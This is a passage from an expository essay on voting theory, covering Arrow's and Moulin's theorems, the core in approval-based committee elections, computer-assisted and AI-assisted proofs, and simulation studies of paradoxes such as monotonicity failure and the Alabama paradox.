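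This led to a stronger axiom, extended justified representation. If a group of voters is large enough for two seats and agrees on two candidates, at least one voter in the group must approve of two or more members of the elected committee. The same applies for larger numbers of seats and candidates. Proportional approval voting passes again, but most of the common committee rules fail, as *Phragmén's Voting Methods and Justified Representation* (2021) reports.

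Even a rule that passes much stronger tests can choose badly. *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (Peters, 2025) proves that proportional approval voting always satisfies a condition called the core when there are up to seven seats. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) showed that this condition can be met for every committee size. The 2025 paper also gives an example with six seats and three voters. One voter approves A, B and C, another approves A, B and D, and the third approves E, F and G. The first two are two-thirds of the voters, so they seem to deserve four of the six seats, which could go to A, B, C and D. But the rule can instead elect A, B, C, E, F and G, because that committee scores the same number of points as A, B, C, D and any two of E, F and G.

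### A flaw in every rule at once

Arrow's theorem is that no rule for turning voters' rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking meets all of the following conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in their now standard form. The rule must return a ranking, possibly with ties, whatever the voters' preferences are. It must satisfy Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives. There must also be no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences always prevail.

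This can reveal a flaw without a counterexample. The Borda count always returns a ranking, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, so we know it violates independence even without Condorcet's 81 ballots. Majority voting between pairs meets every condition except the requirement to return a ranking, so it must sometimes produce a cycle. The same reasoning applies to any future ranking rule.

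The usual proof, which Cato (2013), in *Alternative proofs of Arrow's general possibility theorem*, summarises, looks for groups that always get their way. By Pareto optimality, the whole electorate is such a group. Split any such group into two parts, the Reds and the Blues, and give the voters these rankings:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reds | X | Y | Z |
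| Blues | Y | Z | X |
| Everyone else | Z | X | Y |

Reds and Blues all prefer Y to Z, so the rule ranks Y above Z. If it also ranks Y above X, the Blues have prevailed over everybody else. If it does not, X is at least level with Y and therefore above Z, so the Reds have prevailed over everybody else. By independence, the same group prevails on that pair whatever the voters think of the third option. A further step extends its power to every pair, so a smaller group always gets its way. Repeating the argument eventually leaves a single person, the dictator.

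The rankings in the table form Condorcet's majority cycle, so an old example gave a much more general result.

### Moulin's theorem

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four options and 25 voters, no rule can both satisfy participation and always elect the Condorcet winner when one exists. The proof adds or removes one group of voters at a time. Participation limits how the winner can change at each step, and the steps lead to a profile where a different option is the Condorcet winner.

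Brandt and colleagues later found a shorter proof that needs only 12 voters. Its steps can be followed from these ten ballots:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, D, C |
| 2 | D, C, A, B |
| 3 | B, D, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B, D |

There is no Condorcet winner, so the rule may choose any candidate. Suppose it chooses A or B. The argument for C or D is the same, because swapping A with D and B with C leaves the list of ballots unchanged.

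Two voters who rank the options A, B, C, D now join. The winner must still be A or B, since otherwise the two voters would have done better to stay at home.

Suppose A wins among these 12 voters, and then two with the ranking B, D, C, A leave. They rank A last, so if their departure changed the winner, they would have been better off not voting. A must therefore still win. Next, a voter with the ranking A, C, D, B joins. A must win again, because that voter cannot make their favourite lose by voting. But C now beats each of the others by 6 votes to 5.

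If B wins among the 12, let one D, C, A, B voter leave, followed by two C, A, B, D voters. The departing D, C, A, B voter ranks B last, and the other two rank only D below B. The winner among the nine who remain must therefore be B or D, and both possibilities fail:

| Winner among the nine | Next change | Participation requires | But the Condorcet winner is |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Two B, A, C, D voters join | B | A, by 6–5, 6–5 and 7–4 |
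| D | One A, B, C, D voter leaves; three D, C, B, A voters join | D | B, by 6–5, 6–5 and 7–4 |

Every case leads to a contradiction, so no such rule exists. The same argument works for more than four options if everyone ranks the extra ones at the bottom, where they never win.

The proof doesn't depend on how the rule counts votes, so it applies equally to ranked pairs and to rules that nobody has thought of yet. But with only three options, Moulin found a rule that has both properties. It elects the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad, and settles ties in alphabetical order.

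### Tactical voting

People had noticed for centuries that voters can gain by misrepresenting their preferences. Members of the Institut de France did it under the Borda count, Lhuilier objected to it in Geneva, and Nanson warned about it in 1882. Each was dealing with a particular procedure, so it remained possible that a better one would solve the problem.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about rules that name a single winner from three or more options and let each option win on at least one profile of voters' rankings. Unless such a rule has a dictator, a voter can get a better result on some profile by submitting a false ranking.

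Nanson had praised Ware's method for ruling out one such trick, but the theorem implies that another must work. It doesn't show how easy that trick is. Weaker axioms can distinguish among rules that all fail the stronger one. *Worst-case Strategy-proofness* (Ikeda, 2026) introduces a weaker axiom that focuses on what a voter can gain by lying in a worst-case scenario. Plurality and the Borda count fail it, although both pass a still weaker test from 2020. The rule that elects whichever option the fewest voters rank last can pass Ikeda's axiom, depending on the numbers of voters and options and on how it breaks ties.

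People have known since about 1800 that the Borda count rewards tactical voting, so it would be misleading to say, by that measure, that its flaw took more than 250 years to find. Ikeda's result describes that weakness more precisely. The failure of Thiele's sequential form was a different sort of discovery, because it showed that the rule could leave a group of voters with nothing.

### The error in Arrow's theorem

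Arrow's theorem was false as he first stated it in 1951. Julian Blau pointed this out in 1957, and Arrow corrected the theorem in the second edition of his book in 1963.

The gap concerned which preferences voters could have. The 1951 version required only that voters be free to rank some set of three options in every possible way, and it allowed restrictions on how they ranked any others. Arrow's argument showed that somebody would dictate the ranking of those three, but that person might have no control over the rest and so not be a dictator in the sense the theorem ruled out.

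For example, suppose Ann and Bob rank W, X, Y and Z. They may put X, Y and Z in any order, but each must place W either first or last. The rule copies Ann's order for X, Y and Z, and puts W where Bob puts it. Neither is a dictator, because Ann has no say over W and Bob has no say over the order of the other three. The rule always returns a ranking, and the order of any two options depends only on how Ann and Bob rank those two. It also meets the remaining 1951 conditions: any option can rank above any other, and an option never falls in the result because voters moved it up.

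The example fails if voters may rank W anywhere. Suppose Ann ranks X above Y, while Bob ranks Y above W and W above X. The rule would then have to place X above Y, Y above W and W above X, which is a cycle. Arrow's corrected version requires the rule to handle every possible profile, so the example no longer meets the theorem's conditions.

The error in Arrow's proof took six years to detect and another six to repair, even though other mathematicians had studied the proof closely. Cato notes that Ken-ichi Inada's new proof, published in 1954, had the same fault because Inada had started from Arrow's conditions. Checking each step of a proof may not reveal that its conclusion covers only three options while the theorem covers all of them.

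The damage was limited, because the corrected theorem still applies to any rule meant for unrestricted rankings. But anyone who had used the 1951 version to reject a rule like Ann and Bob's would have been wrong. In *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, Murakami (1961) accepted Blau's criticism but thought it less serious than it looked, and objected that Blau's revision relied on much stronger assumptions than Arrow's.

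### Is one bad profile enough to condemn a rule?

A rule violates an axiom whether it fails on one contrived profile or on half of all profiles. Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022), in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, point out that by this standard every voting rule violates at least some common-sense axioms. A list of failures therefore gives little help in choosing among rules. *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* (2021) considers someone who wants a rule that elects Condorcet winners and satisfies participation. The Copeland rule, Llull's method of counting pairwise victories, meets only the first requirement, and plurality meets only the second.

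One reply is that the axioms were never meant as a list that a good rule must satisfy in full. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow called his conditions value judgements and recognised that satisfying them all is sometimes undesirable. Some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, have concluded from Arrow's theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. That conclusion follows only if every condition is indispensable, and independence in particular is controversial.

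Another reply is to measure how fragile the failures are. In 2020 the computer scientist Lirong Xia proposed a way to do this, which Flanigan and colleagues slightly simplify. An adversary picks the worst possible profile, and then every ballot is changed slightly at random. If the rule is very likely to satisfy the axiom after these changes, the original failure depended on an unlikely coincidence.

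Failures to elect a Condorcet winner persist after small random changes to the votes, as do failures of independence. In the 17-voter instant-runoff election where B beats each rival 11 to 6, B is eliminated with five first choices against six each for A and C. With 17 million voters in the same proportions, B would still be the Condorcet winner and still have the fewest first choices after such changes. Failures of participation, monotonicity and resistance to tactical voting tend to disappear in large electorates, because a few voters can change the result only if it is close to a tie.

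This is reassuring about individual voters and small groups, but not about large blocs. In the same enlarged election, C wins if everyone votes, but B wins if two million of A's supporters, who prefer B to C, stay at home. Random changes to a few ballots would not remove their reason to stay away.

The noise may also need an enormous electorate to work. Flanigan and colleagues consider a realistic kind of noise that is much more likely to swap two neighbouring names on a ballot than to change the ballot completely. This noise helps plurality and the Borda count resist tactical voting fairly quickly as the number of voters grows. But under the rule that elects the candidate with the fewest last places, the number of voters required can grow exponentially with the number of candidates.

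Researchers can also estimate how often a rule breaks an axiom on typical ballots. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) does this for procedures that choose which voting rule to use. With ten or more options, violations of monotonicity occurred less than 5 per cent of the time under all but one of the preference distributions tested.

Whether a low failure rate is good enough depends on how much harm a failure does. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) suggests that judging rules by their worst case may suit political elections, which are infrequent and important, but not the many small group decisions that software can now help people make. *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion* (2021) argues that rare failures can still be too common. In its analysis, the chance of a violation shrinks only with the square root of the number of voters, so it might be about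 one in a thousand for a million voters. Suppose that after a violation every voter complains on social media, and each complaint annoys everyone who reads it. If a million voters each read a million complaints, that makes a trillion annoyances. Multiplied by the one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation, the expected number is a thousand annoyances per voter, and it rises as the electorate grows.

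## What have computer search and AI found?

Moulin's theorem left open whether a rule for fewer than 25 voters, such as a hiring committee of nine, could satisfy participation and always elect the Condorcet winner. Brandt and colleagues answered the question in 2016 with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once.

### Turning axioms into yes-or-no conditions

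A voting rule amounts to a long list that names a winner for every profile. To describe every possible list, Brandt and colleagues used one yes-or-no variable for each profile and each option, which is true if that option wins on that profile. The requirements then become conditions on the variables:

1. On each profile, exactly one of the four options wins.
2. If a profile has a Condorcet winner, that option wins.
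3. If B wins on a profile and a voter who ranks the options A, B, C, D joins, then A or B wins on the enlarged profile. Otherwise the voter would have done better to stay at home. Similar conditions cover every other winner and ranking.

If the solver finds values that meet all the conditions, those values define a complete voting rule. If it proves that no such values exist, no rule has both properties.

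The search is difficult because there are so many profiles. Voters can rank four options in 24 ways, so seven voters can fill in their ballots in about 4.6 billion ways, and 12 voters in about 37 million billion. Brandt and colleagues therefore began with rules that depend only on the margins of the head-to-head votes, because many profiles share the same margins. Up to 11 voters can produce only 1,204,215 different sets of margins. Even so, for 15 voters the solver had to handle 2 billion conditions on 50 million variables, which took 50 minutes.

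With 12 voters, the solver proved that no rule based on margins has both properties. A rule that used more of the information on the ballots might still have worked. To exclude that possibility, Brandt and colleagues first used another program to remove conditions until only a small contradictory set remained. The profiles in this set used only 10 of the 24 rankings, and all of them contained the same four ballots. The researchers then dropped the assumption that the rule depends on margins and searched only profiles made from those four ballots and 10 rankings. The solver found a contradiction there too. This is the 12-voter proof that starts from ten ballots, and it is short enough for a person to follow.

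The solver had dealt only with four options, so extending the result to more options took a separate argument. Suppose that every voter ranks the extra options below the original four. With only one voter, that voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner, so no extra option wins. Now let other voters join one at a time. If one of the original four is winning, an extra option cannot win after a voter joins, because that voter would prefer the earlier result, which would violate participation. Extra options therefore never win, and the proof for four options still applies. The result also covers larger electorates, because a rule for 20 voters must also work when only 12 turn up.

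The solver found a rule that works for 11 voters. The rule is a table with an entry for each of the 1,204,215 sets of margins, and it has no simple formula. In 99.8 per cent of the entries it agrees with the maximin rule, which elects an option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. But maximin cannot satisfy participation with seven or more voters, however it breaks ties. A committee of up to 11 people choosing among four options can therefore use a rule with both of Moulin's properties by looking up the winner in a table.

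The same method improved a related theorem about rules that can name several tied winners. If voters judge a tie by the option they like least, the earlier proof needed 971 voters, at least five options and an additional axiom. Brandt and colleagues needed 14 voters, four options and no additional axiom.

### A conjecture that survived every small case

The search for Moulin's theorem was conclusive because the argument about extra options covered every case the solver had not checked. Without such an argument, a search that finds nothing is evidence only about the cases it checked.

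In 1990 the political scientist Thomas Schwartz proposed a rule called the tournament equilibrium set. It uses only the result of each head-to-head vote, and it can choose several winners. Its guiding idea is that a defeat by a strong opponent should count for more than a defeat by a weak one (Dickey and Terzoglou, *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness*, 2026).

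The rule determines which defeats count by applying itself to all the options that beat a given option. The winners of this smaller contest are that option's serious challengers. The rule then identifies every group that contains all the serious challengers of its members, and elects the members of each such group that has no smaller one inside it.

For example, suppose that A beats B and D, B beats C, C beats A and D, and D beats B:

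| Option | Loses to | Serious challenger |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | C |
| B | A and D | A, which beats D |
| C | B | B |
| D | A and C | C, which beats A |

A, B and C win because every serious challenger to any of them is also in the group. D beats B, but this does not help D, because A is a stronger opponent of B.

Schwartz conjectured that there is always exactly one smallest group. Yang (2016), in *A Further Step Towards an Understanding of the Tournament Equilibrium Set*, notes that the conjecture is equivalent to the rule having any one of several desirable properties. These include monotonicity and the strong superset property, which Brandt (2008), in *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*, defines to mean that removing losing options never changes the set of winners. Brandt also derived other results that would hold if Schwartz was right.

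By 2010 researchers had checked every possible pattern of head-to-head results for up to 12 options and found no violation of the conjecture. Twelve options form 66 pairs, which give about 154 billion patterns when those that differ only in the options' names are counted once. Experiments with more options suggested that any counterexamples must be extremely rare.

In 2013 eight researchers proved the conjecture false. They used the probabilistic method, which proves that an object exists by showing that a random construction has some chance of producing it. Their counterexample had about 10^136 options, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could write it down.

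Brandt and Seedig (2013), in *A tournament of order 24 with two disjoint TEQ-retentive sets*, soon gave a much smaller counterexample, with 24 options in two groups of 12. Both groups have the same internal pattern of wins and losses. One group is split into halves X1 and X2, and the other into halves Y1 and Y2. Every option in X1 beats every option in Y2. In the same way, Y2 beats X2, X2 beats Y1, and Y1 beats X1. Every option therefore loses to six options in the other group, but all its serious challengers come from its own group. Both groups meet the rule's test, and they have no options in common.

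Dickey and Terzoglou's work helps to explain why checking small cases had revealed so little. They prove that the conjecture holds whenever some option loses to four others or fewer. With ten or fewer options, the average number of defeats is at most 4.5, so there is always such an option and no counterexample can exist. With 11 options, a counterexample would need every option to lose exactly five times, and with 12 the condition is only slightly looser. Hardly any of the billions of cases the search had covered could have been counterexamples.

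Yang later proved that the conjecture holds for up to 14 options, so the smallest counterexample has between 15 and 24. Yang attributes the discovery of the 24-option counterexample to an exhaustive search, whereas Brandt and Seedig credit new insights into the structure of such rules. There are about 10^59 patterns with 24 options, too many to try them all, so any search must have been limited to patterns with a special structure.

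The failure matters little in practice. Brandt and Seedig say the 2013 counterexample is too large to have practical consequences for the rule, and Yang points out that most real choices involve few options. A more serious drawback of the rule is that its winners can be very hard to compute. But for 23 years, people had been more inclined to believe a false claim because no one had found a counterexample.

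### What it means for a committee to be in the core

The core is a standard for electing committees when voters approve as many candidates as they like. If six voters fill three seats, any two voters deserve one seat and any four deserve two. A group has a valid objection to a committee if every member approves more candidates in some other set than in the committee, and that set is no larger than the number of seats the group deserves. A committee is in the core if no group has a valid objection.

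Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*, give an example with six voters, five candidates and three seats:

| Voters | Candidates they approve |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, D |
| 2 | B, E |
| 1 | D, E |

The committee A, C, E is not in the core. The four voters in the middle two rows deserve two seats, and all of them would do better with B and E. Two would go from no approved candidates to one, and the other two from one to two. The committee B, D, E is in the core.

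When Aziz and colleagues introduced this standard in 2016, every rule they examined sometimes chose a committee outside the core. The rules could have been at fault, or some elections might have an empty core, meaning that every committee faces a valid objection. Aziz and colleagues thought the condition seemed too demanding, but in 2020 Yu Cheng and three co-authors conjectured that the core is never empty. They had proved this for three seats and checked by computer all elections in which the numbers of voters and candidates add up to 14 or less.

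### A decade of partial answers

An election has an empty core only if there is a valid objection to every possible committee, so searching directly for such an election is slow. Peters reports that one attempt with seven candidates and four seats had not finished after 37 hours.

In 2025 Peters avoided the problem by studying a single rule, Thiele's proportional approval voting. The computer could then take one committee at a time, instead of considering them all at once, and check whether any mix of ballots would make the rule choose it even though some group had a valid objection. No such mix exists for up to seven seats. For eight seats, at least one of the committees tied for the highest score is always in the core. Peters also showed, by applying the rule repeatedly, that the core is never empty with up to 15 candidates. These results hold for any number of voters.

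Berker and colleagues searched without assuming any rule. They used mixed-integer programming, which allows some variables to be fractions. Each fraction was the share of voters casting a particular ballot, so one calculation covered electorates of every size. A SAT solver would have been hard to use because it needs a fixed number of voters and slows down as that number grows.

Their program also measured how close the core came to being empty. For any electorate, it looked for the committee that was safest from objections, and calculated how many more supporters the strongest objection to it would need. It then searched for the electorate in which this shortfall was smallest. With up to seven candidates, there was always a shortfall:

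| Seats | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest shortfall, as a share of all voters | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/20 | 1/30 | 1/42 |

With eight candidates and four seats, the program did not finish within 72 hours. In the cases it did finish, the smallest shortfall with *k* seats was 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), however many candidates there were. Berker and colleagues proved that the smallest shortfall can never be larger than this, but they could prove that it is never smaller only in special cases. If it is never smaller in any case, the core is never empty.

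This was better evidence than the checks of Schwartz's conjecture, which showed only whether a case was a counterexample and not how close it came to being one. In every case Berker and colleagues could solve, the margin followed a simple formula. This was still not a proof, since the margin shrinks as the number of seats grows, and a pattern seen with seven candidates could have failed with 20.

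*Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proves that the core is never empty if voters cast at most seven different ballots. The proof starts from a committee on which candidates can hold fractions of a seat, where a version of the core is known always to exist, and rounds the fractions to whole seats. Rounding always works with up to five different ballots. With six, a computer found 50 basic patterns in which rounding fails, and with seven it found 54,985, though many of these could not arise from the starting committees used in the proof. The paper shows that the core is still not empty in all the remaining cases.

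Fang (2026), in *The Deterministic Hare Core Is Nonempty for Nine-Seat Approval Elections*, extended Peters's result from eight seats to nine, again using a computer to check many cases. Results up to then showed that an election with an empty core would need at least ten seats, 16 candidates and eight different ballots. The same month, a general proof made these bounds unnecessary.

### Why the core is never empty

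In September 2026, Becker and colleagues proved that every election of this kind has a committee in the core. The main idea came from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra.

The proof gives each voter one unit of imaginary money. Voters can pay elected candidates they approve, and they keep the rest in reserve. Let *q* be the number of voters who deserve one seat, which is the number of voters divided by the number of seats. A committee is in the core if there are payments that meet three conditions:

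1. No voter pays any candidate more than that voter keeps in reserve.
2. No elected candidate receives more than *q* in total.
3. The supporters of any losing candidate have less than *q* in reserve between them.

In the six-voter example, *q* is 2. If B, D and E are elected, each voter can divide their money equally between the reserve and the elected candidates they approve. B receives 1/2 from one voter and 1/3 from each of four others, which is less than 2. A and C each have only one supporter, who has 1/2 in reserve. All three conditions hold. But if A, C and E are elected, the two voters who approve B and D have nobody to pay, so they keep 2 units between them. B's other supporters also have money in reserve, so condition 3 fails.

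To see why the conditions rule out a valid objection, suppose that every member of some group prefers another slate, meaning that each approves more candidates on it than on the committee. Let each member pay approved candidates who were already elected the same as before, and pay each approved newcomer the full amount of their reserve. We can match each approved candidate a member loses with a different approved newcomer, with at least one newcomer left over. By condition 1, the member pays each replacement at least as much as the candidate it replaces, and also pays the full reserve to the additional newcomer. Every member therefore pays at least one unit in total.

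The group then pays at least as many units as it has members. But by conditions 2 and 3, each candidate on the slate receives at most *q*, and newcomers receive less than *q*. So the group has fewer than *q* members for each candidate on the slate, which is too few to deserve the slate.

It remains to show that a suitable committee always exists. Proportional approval voting comes close to providing one. Suppose each voter divides the money equally, as in the example. A voter who approves two elected candidates keeps 1/3, and under Thiele's scoring a third approved candidate would add 1/3 to the committee's score. If the supporters of a losing candidate had *q* in reserve, electing that candidate would add at least *q* to the score. By the same swap argument used for Kim's supporters, removing another member would then lower the score by less than the new candidate had raised it, so the original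 committee could not have had the highest score. Condition 3 therefore holds.

Condition 2 can fail, however. In an example with four voters and eight seats, *q* is 1/2, but two of the elected candidates receive 2/3 each.

The new rule lets voters make unequal payments, and it chooses the committee and the payments together. It scores each voter's division of the money by harmonic entropy, which is higher when the amounts are more equal and matches the score under Thiele's rule when they are all equal. If another approved candidate joins the committee, the voter takes money from the largest amounts to pay the new candidate. For example, a voter with amounts of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 reduces the two larger ones to 5/18 each and pays the new candidate 5/18. The measure is designed so that this raises the voter's score by exactly the old reserve, which is 1/2 here. The swap argument can then be repeated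 while keeping every candidate's income at or below *q*. The committee and payments with the highest total score therefore meet all three conditions.

A committee is in the core if no single swap raises its score by more than a small amount. A computer can find such a committee quickly, so it doesn't need to find the highest-scoring one, which can take too long in a large election.

Becker and colleagues also proved the result for a stricter version of the core, in which slightly smaller groups can object. The shortfall is therefore always at least 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), so the pattern that Berker and colleagues found with up to seven candidates holds for every size.

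### What the AI models contributed

According to Becker and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra found both the rule and the proof in a long interactive session. They first asked it for committees that come close to the core. It reached an approximation factor of about 2.065, where 1 would be exact, and their repeated prompts to improve on this led to the idea of scoring voters' payments. They suggested aiming for a property stronger than the core, and this property turned out to have a simpler structure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped to simplify and explain the argument.

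Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* lists the problem as solved by humans and AI together. Peters told Epoch AI that the team would probably not have found the proof without Astra, but that Astra did not seem able to solve the problem from a simple prompt. Epoch AI had originally challenged people to construct an election with an empty core. No such election exists, so every attempt to construct one was bound to fail. Before the proof, nobody could have told whether attempts failed because such an election was hard to find or because there was none.

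A search for counterexamples had already led unexpectedly to progress on a proof. While working on the result for seven ballots, the authors asked GPT-5.4 to speed up a program that searched for an empty core. The model did so with a branch of mathematics they had not been using, and they realised it could help them prove that the core exists. Another model, Claude Fable 5, then found a way to extend their proof from five different ballots to six.

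AI models also made a known flaw easier to see. The Method of Equal Shares, which several cities in Poland, Switzerland and the Netherlands use to decide on local spending, gives all voters an equal budget. Each candidate costs one unit, which their supporters share as equally as they can. The method repeatedly elects the candidate who costs each supporter least. GPT-5.4 found an election with 36 voters in which the result is outside the core however the method breaks ties, and GPT-5.5 reduced it to nine. There are 27 seats, so each voter has a budget of 3:

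| Candidates | Approved by voters |
|---|---|
| 18 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 7, 8 |
| 3 | 7, 9 |
| 3 | 8, 9 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 |

The 18 candidates in the top row have the most supporters, so they cost each supporter the least, at 1/6 per candidate. Electing them uses up the budgets of voters 1 to 6. The other three voters then spend their budgets on the nine candidates in the next three rows, each paying 1/2 for every candidate they support there.

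But voters 1 to 4 and 7 to 9 are seven of the nine voters, so they deserve 21 seats. If they gave those seats to the 21 candidates in the last three rows, voters 1 to 4 would each have 21 approved candidates instead of 18, and voters 7 to 9 would each have seven instead of six. Peters and Piotr Skowron, who introduced the method, had already published a larger example of this failure in 2020, but a reader can check the models' example by hand.

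Ordinary computer search has disproved at least one published conjecture in this area. Berker and colleagues changed their program to look for committees that are in the core but lack a related property based on prices, and the elections it found were counterexamples to the conjecture about that property.

### What proof checkers add

Readers have to trust a solver's result that no counterexample exists unless it comes with evidence. Peters's calculations provide this evidence as a list of whole numbers for each set of conditions that cannot all hold. Multiplying the conditions by these numbers and adding them up gives an obvious contradiction, such as zero being less than minus one. Anyone can check the sum without running the original search.

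Proof checkers apply the same idea to whole theorems. In a language such as Lean, the author writes out every definition and step, and a program checks that each step follows. The ABCVotingLean project, which collects formal proofs about approval-based elections, has verified the theorem that the core is never empty. For the earlier result on up to five different ballots, GPT-5.5 wrote the Lean proof in about ten hours. These checks are especially useful when an AI model supplies the argument, because a long proof can be convincing and still contain a mistake.

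Arrow's 1951 theorem was false as stated, and Inada repeated the error in 1954. A proof checker such as Lean would have rejected both proofs.

But a checker cannot determine whether a definition captures what people want. In the earlier example with three voters and six seats, two of the voters seem to deserve a fourth seat for D. The committee A, B, C, E, F, G leaves D out but is still in the core, because an objection counts only if everybody in the group gains, and only one of the two voters approves D. A formal proof would confirm that the committee is in the core. Someone who thinks those two voters deserve four seats would have to argue for a different standard.

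## What do simulations and real ballots reveal?

When Fishburn and Brams described the no-show paradox in 1983, they knew of no attempt to estimate how often such flaws occur. According to *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions*, they asked whether these flaws were "sufficiently rare as to cause no practical concern".

In the 1990s, Allard estimated that monotonicity would fail less than once a century if Britain adopted this kind of voting. That same decade, Bradley, the chief electoral officer for Northern Ireland, reported no sign of a failure in 22 years of elections under the single transferable vote. Miller (2012) points out in *Closeness Matters* that Bradley's experience proves little, because an ordinary count cannot reveal such a failure. Estimating how often failures occur requires testing many profiles, real or invented.

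### Why estimates range from under 1 to 51 per cent

Researchers simulate elections with a program that generates sets of ballots, counts each set and checks it for the flaw. How often the flaw appears depends heavily on how the program generates the ballots. In an "impartial culture", each voter is equally likely to cast any of the six possible rankings of three candidates. In an "impartial anonymous culture", every way of dividing the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. In a spatial model, voters and candidates are points on a map of political opinion, and voters rank the candidates by distance.

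Miller reports that in 12.16 per cent of elections in a large impartial culture, the instant-runoff winner could lose by gaining votes. The figure is 4.51 per cent in an impartial anonymous culture.

With three candidates and a large electorate, this failure is possible when the eliminated candidate would have beaten the winner head to head and had more than a quarter of the first choices. The second condition is necessary because the winner has to take enough votes from the other finalist to push that finalist into last place. If the eliminated candidate has less than a quarter of the vote, the winner reaches a majority first and wins at once. In a large impartial culture, each candidate gets almost exactly a third of the first choices, so every election meets the second condition, but few real elections are that close.

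Miller generated three sets of 256,000 elections. Among elections in which the last-placed candidate had more than 25 per cent of the first choices, 10 to 15 per cent were vulnerable, rising to about 45 per cent in the closest contests. Miller also used the results of 2,642 three-party constituency contests in England from the five general elections between 1992 and 2010, filling in the second choices from surveys. Only 1 to 2 per cent of these contests were vulnerable, but in 95 per cent of them the last-placed party had 25 per cent of the vote or less. Among the closest three-way contests, about half were vulnerable.

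In *Frequency of monotonicity failure under Instant Runoff Voting*, Ornstein and Norman (2014) used a spatial model with two political dimensions and three candidates, who changed their positions in response to imaginary polls. The share of elections vulnerable to monotonicity failure ranged from 0.7 to 51 per cent, depending on which of four voter distributions they used and how long the candidates had to adapt. Ornstein and Norman concluded that reformers should be wary of instant runoff.

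Nagel (2013), in *Comments on Ornstein and Norman*, accepts the figures but not the conclusion. Nagel argues that most real elections have only two serious candidates, and that other rules have flaws too. For example, a conventional runoff between the top two has exactly the same problem when there are three candidates. Miller's paper has a good answer to the first point. People recommend instant runoff because it lets third candidates compete without splitting the vote, so adopting it would probably produce more of the close three-way contests in which failures are common. But Nagel is right that knowing one rule's failure rate isn't enough to judge another rule better.

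Plassmann and Tideman (2013) compared 14 voting rules in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?* They tuned a spatial model to match rankings from real elections and surveys, then used it to simulate a million elections for each of 16 electorate sizes, from 10 voters to 1,000,001. In 0.13 per cent of the instant-runoff elections with 100 voters, one person could hurt the winner by ranking the winner higher. The figure was about 1 per cent in a smaller test that let any number of voters change their ballots.

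Testing groups of voters took too long in large electorates, but other results in the paper limit the share of elections that could have been vulnerable. If the eliminated candidate would have beaten the winner, either the eliminated candidate is the Condorcet winner or there is a majority cycle. With a million voters, instant runoff rejected a Condorcet winner in 0.3 per cent of elections, and cycles occurred in 0.09 per cent, so at most about 0.4 per cent were vulnerable. Plurality rejected a Condorcet winner much more often, in 4.5 per cent of elections.

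### How likely is the Alabama paradox?

For Hamilton's method, a formula can replace simulation. In *The Probability of the Alabama Paradox*, Janson and Linusson (2011) fixed the states' populations, chose the size of the house at random, and calculated the chance that adding one seat would make a state lose one. If three states have shares *p*, *q* and *r* of the population, from largest to smallest, only the smallest can lose a seat, and the chance is (*p* − *r*)(*q* − *r*)/3.

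If the smallest of three states loses a seat when the house grows by one, the other two must each gain one. For this to happen, the smallest state must hold the last seat the method awards, which has a one-in-three chance, and both larger states must overtake its fraction. Each larger state's chance of doing so equals its share minus the smallest state's share, because its quota rises by that much more when the house gains a seat.

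In the earlier example where B falls from three seats to two, the shares are 0.678, 0.207 and 0.115. The formula gives 0.017, so B would lose a seat about once in every 58 increases. Averaged over all possible populations of three states, the chance is 1 in 36.

With many states of random sizes, an average of about 0.123 states lose a seat each time the house grows. At that rate, the 75 increases in Seaton's table would produce about nine losses. This suggests that the paradox was never rare, although it is not a forecast for the real populations of 1880, and the first 24 increases in the table produced no losses.

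Citing Balinski and Young's history of apportionment, Janson and Linusson add that someone had already observed the paradox in 1871, in the case of Rhode Island, but that it went largely unnoticed. If so, the paradox was first observed ten years before Seaton's letter.

### What Alaska's ballots showed

In August 2022 Alaska used ranked-choice voting for the first time, in a special election for the US House. Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, both Republicans, ran against Mary Peltola, a Democrat. Begich had the fewest first choices and was eliminated, and Peltola then beat Palin.

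Because Palin was never eliminated, the official count did not use her supporters' second choices, which are needed to work out how Begich would have done against Peltola. Alaska published the ballot data, and Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) used it to analyze that matchup in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*. Among Palin's voters, 34,049 ranked Begich second and only 3,652 ranked Peltola second. Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 votes to 79,451, and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618, so he was the Condorcet winner.

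The election was also open to a failure of monotonicity and to the no-show paradox:

| | First choices for Begich, Palin, Peltola | Drops out | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots as cast | 53,810; 58,973; 75,799 | Begich | Peltola beats Palin, 91,266 to 86,026 |
| 6,000 people who voted only for Palin put Peltola first and Palin second | 53,810; 52,973; 81,799 | Palin | Begich beats Peltola, 87,859 to 85,451 |
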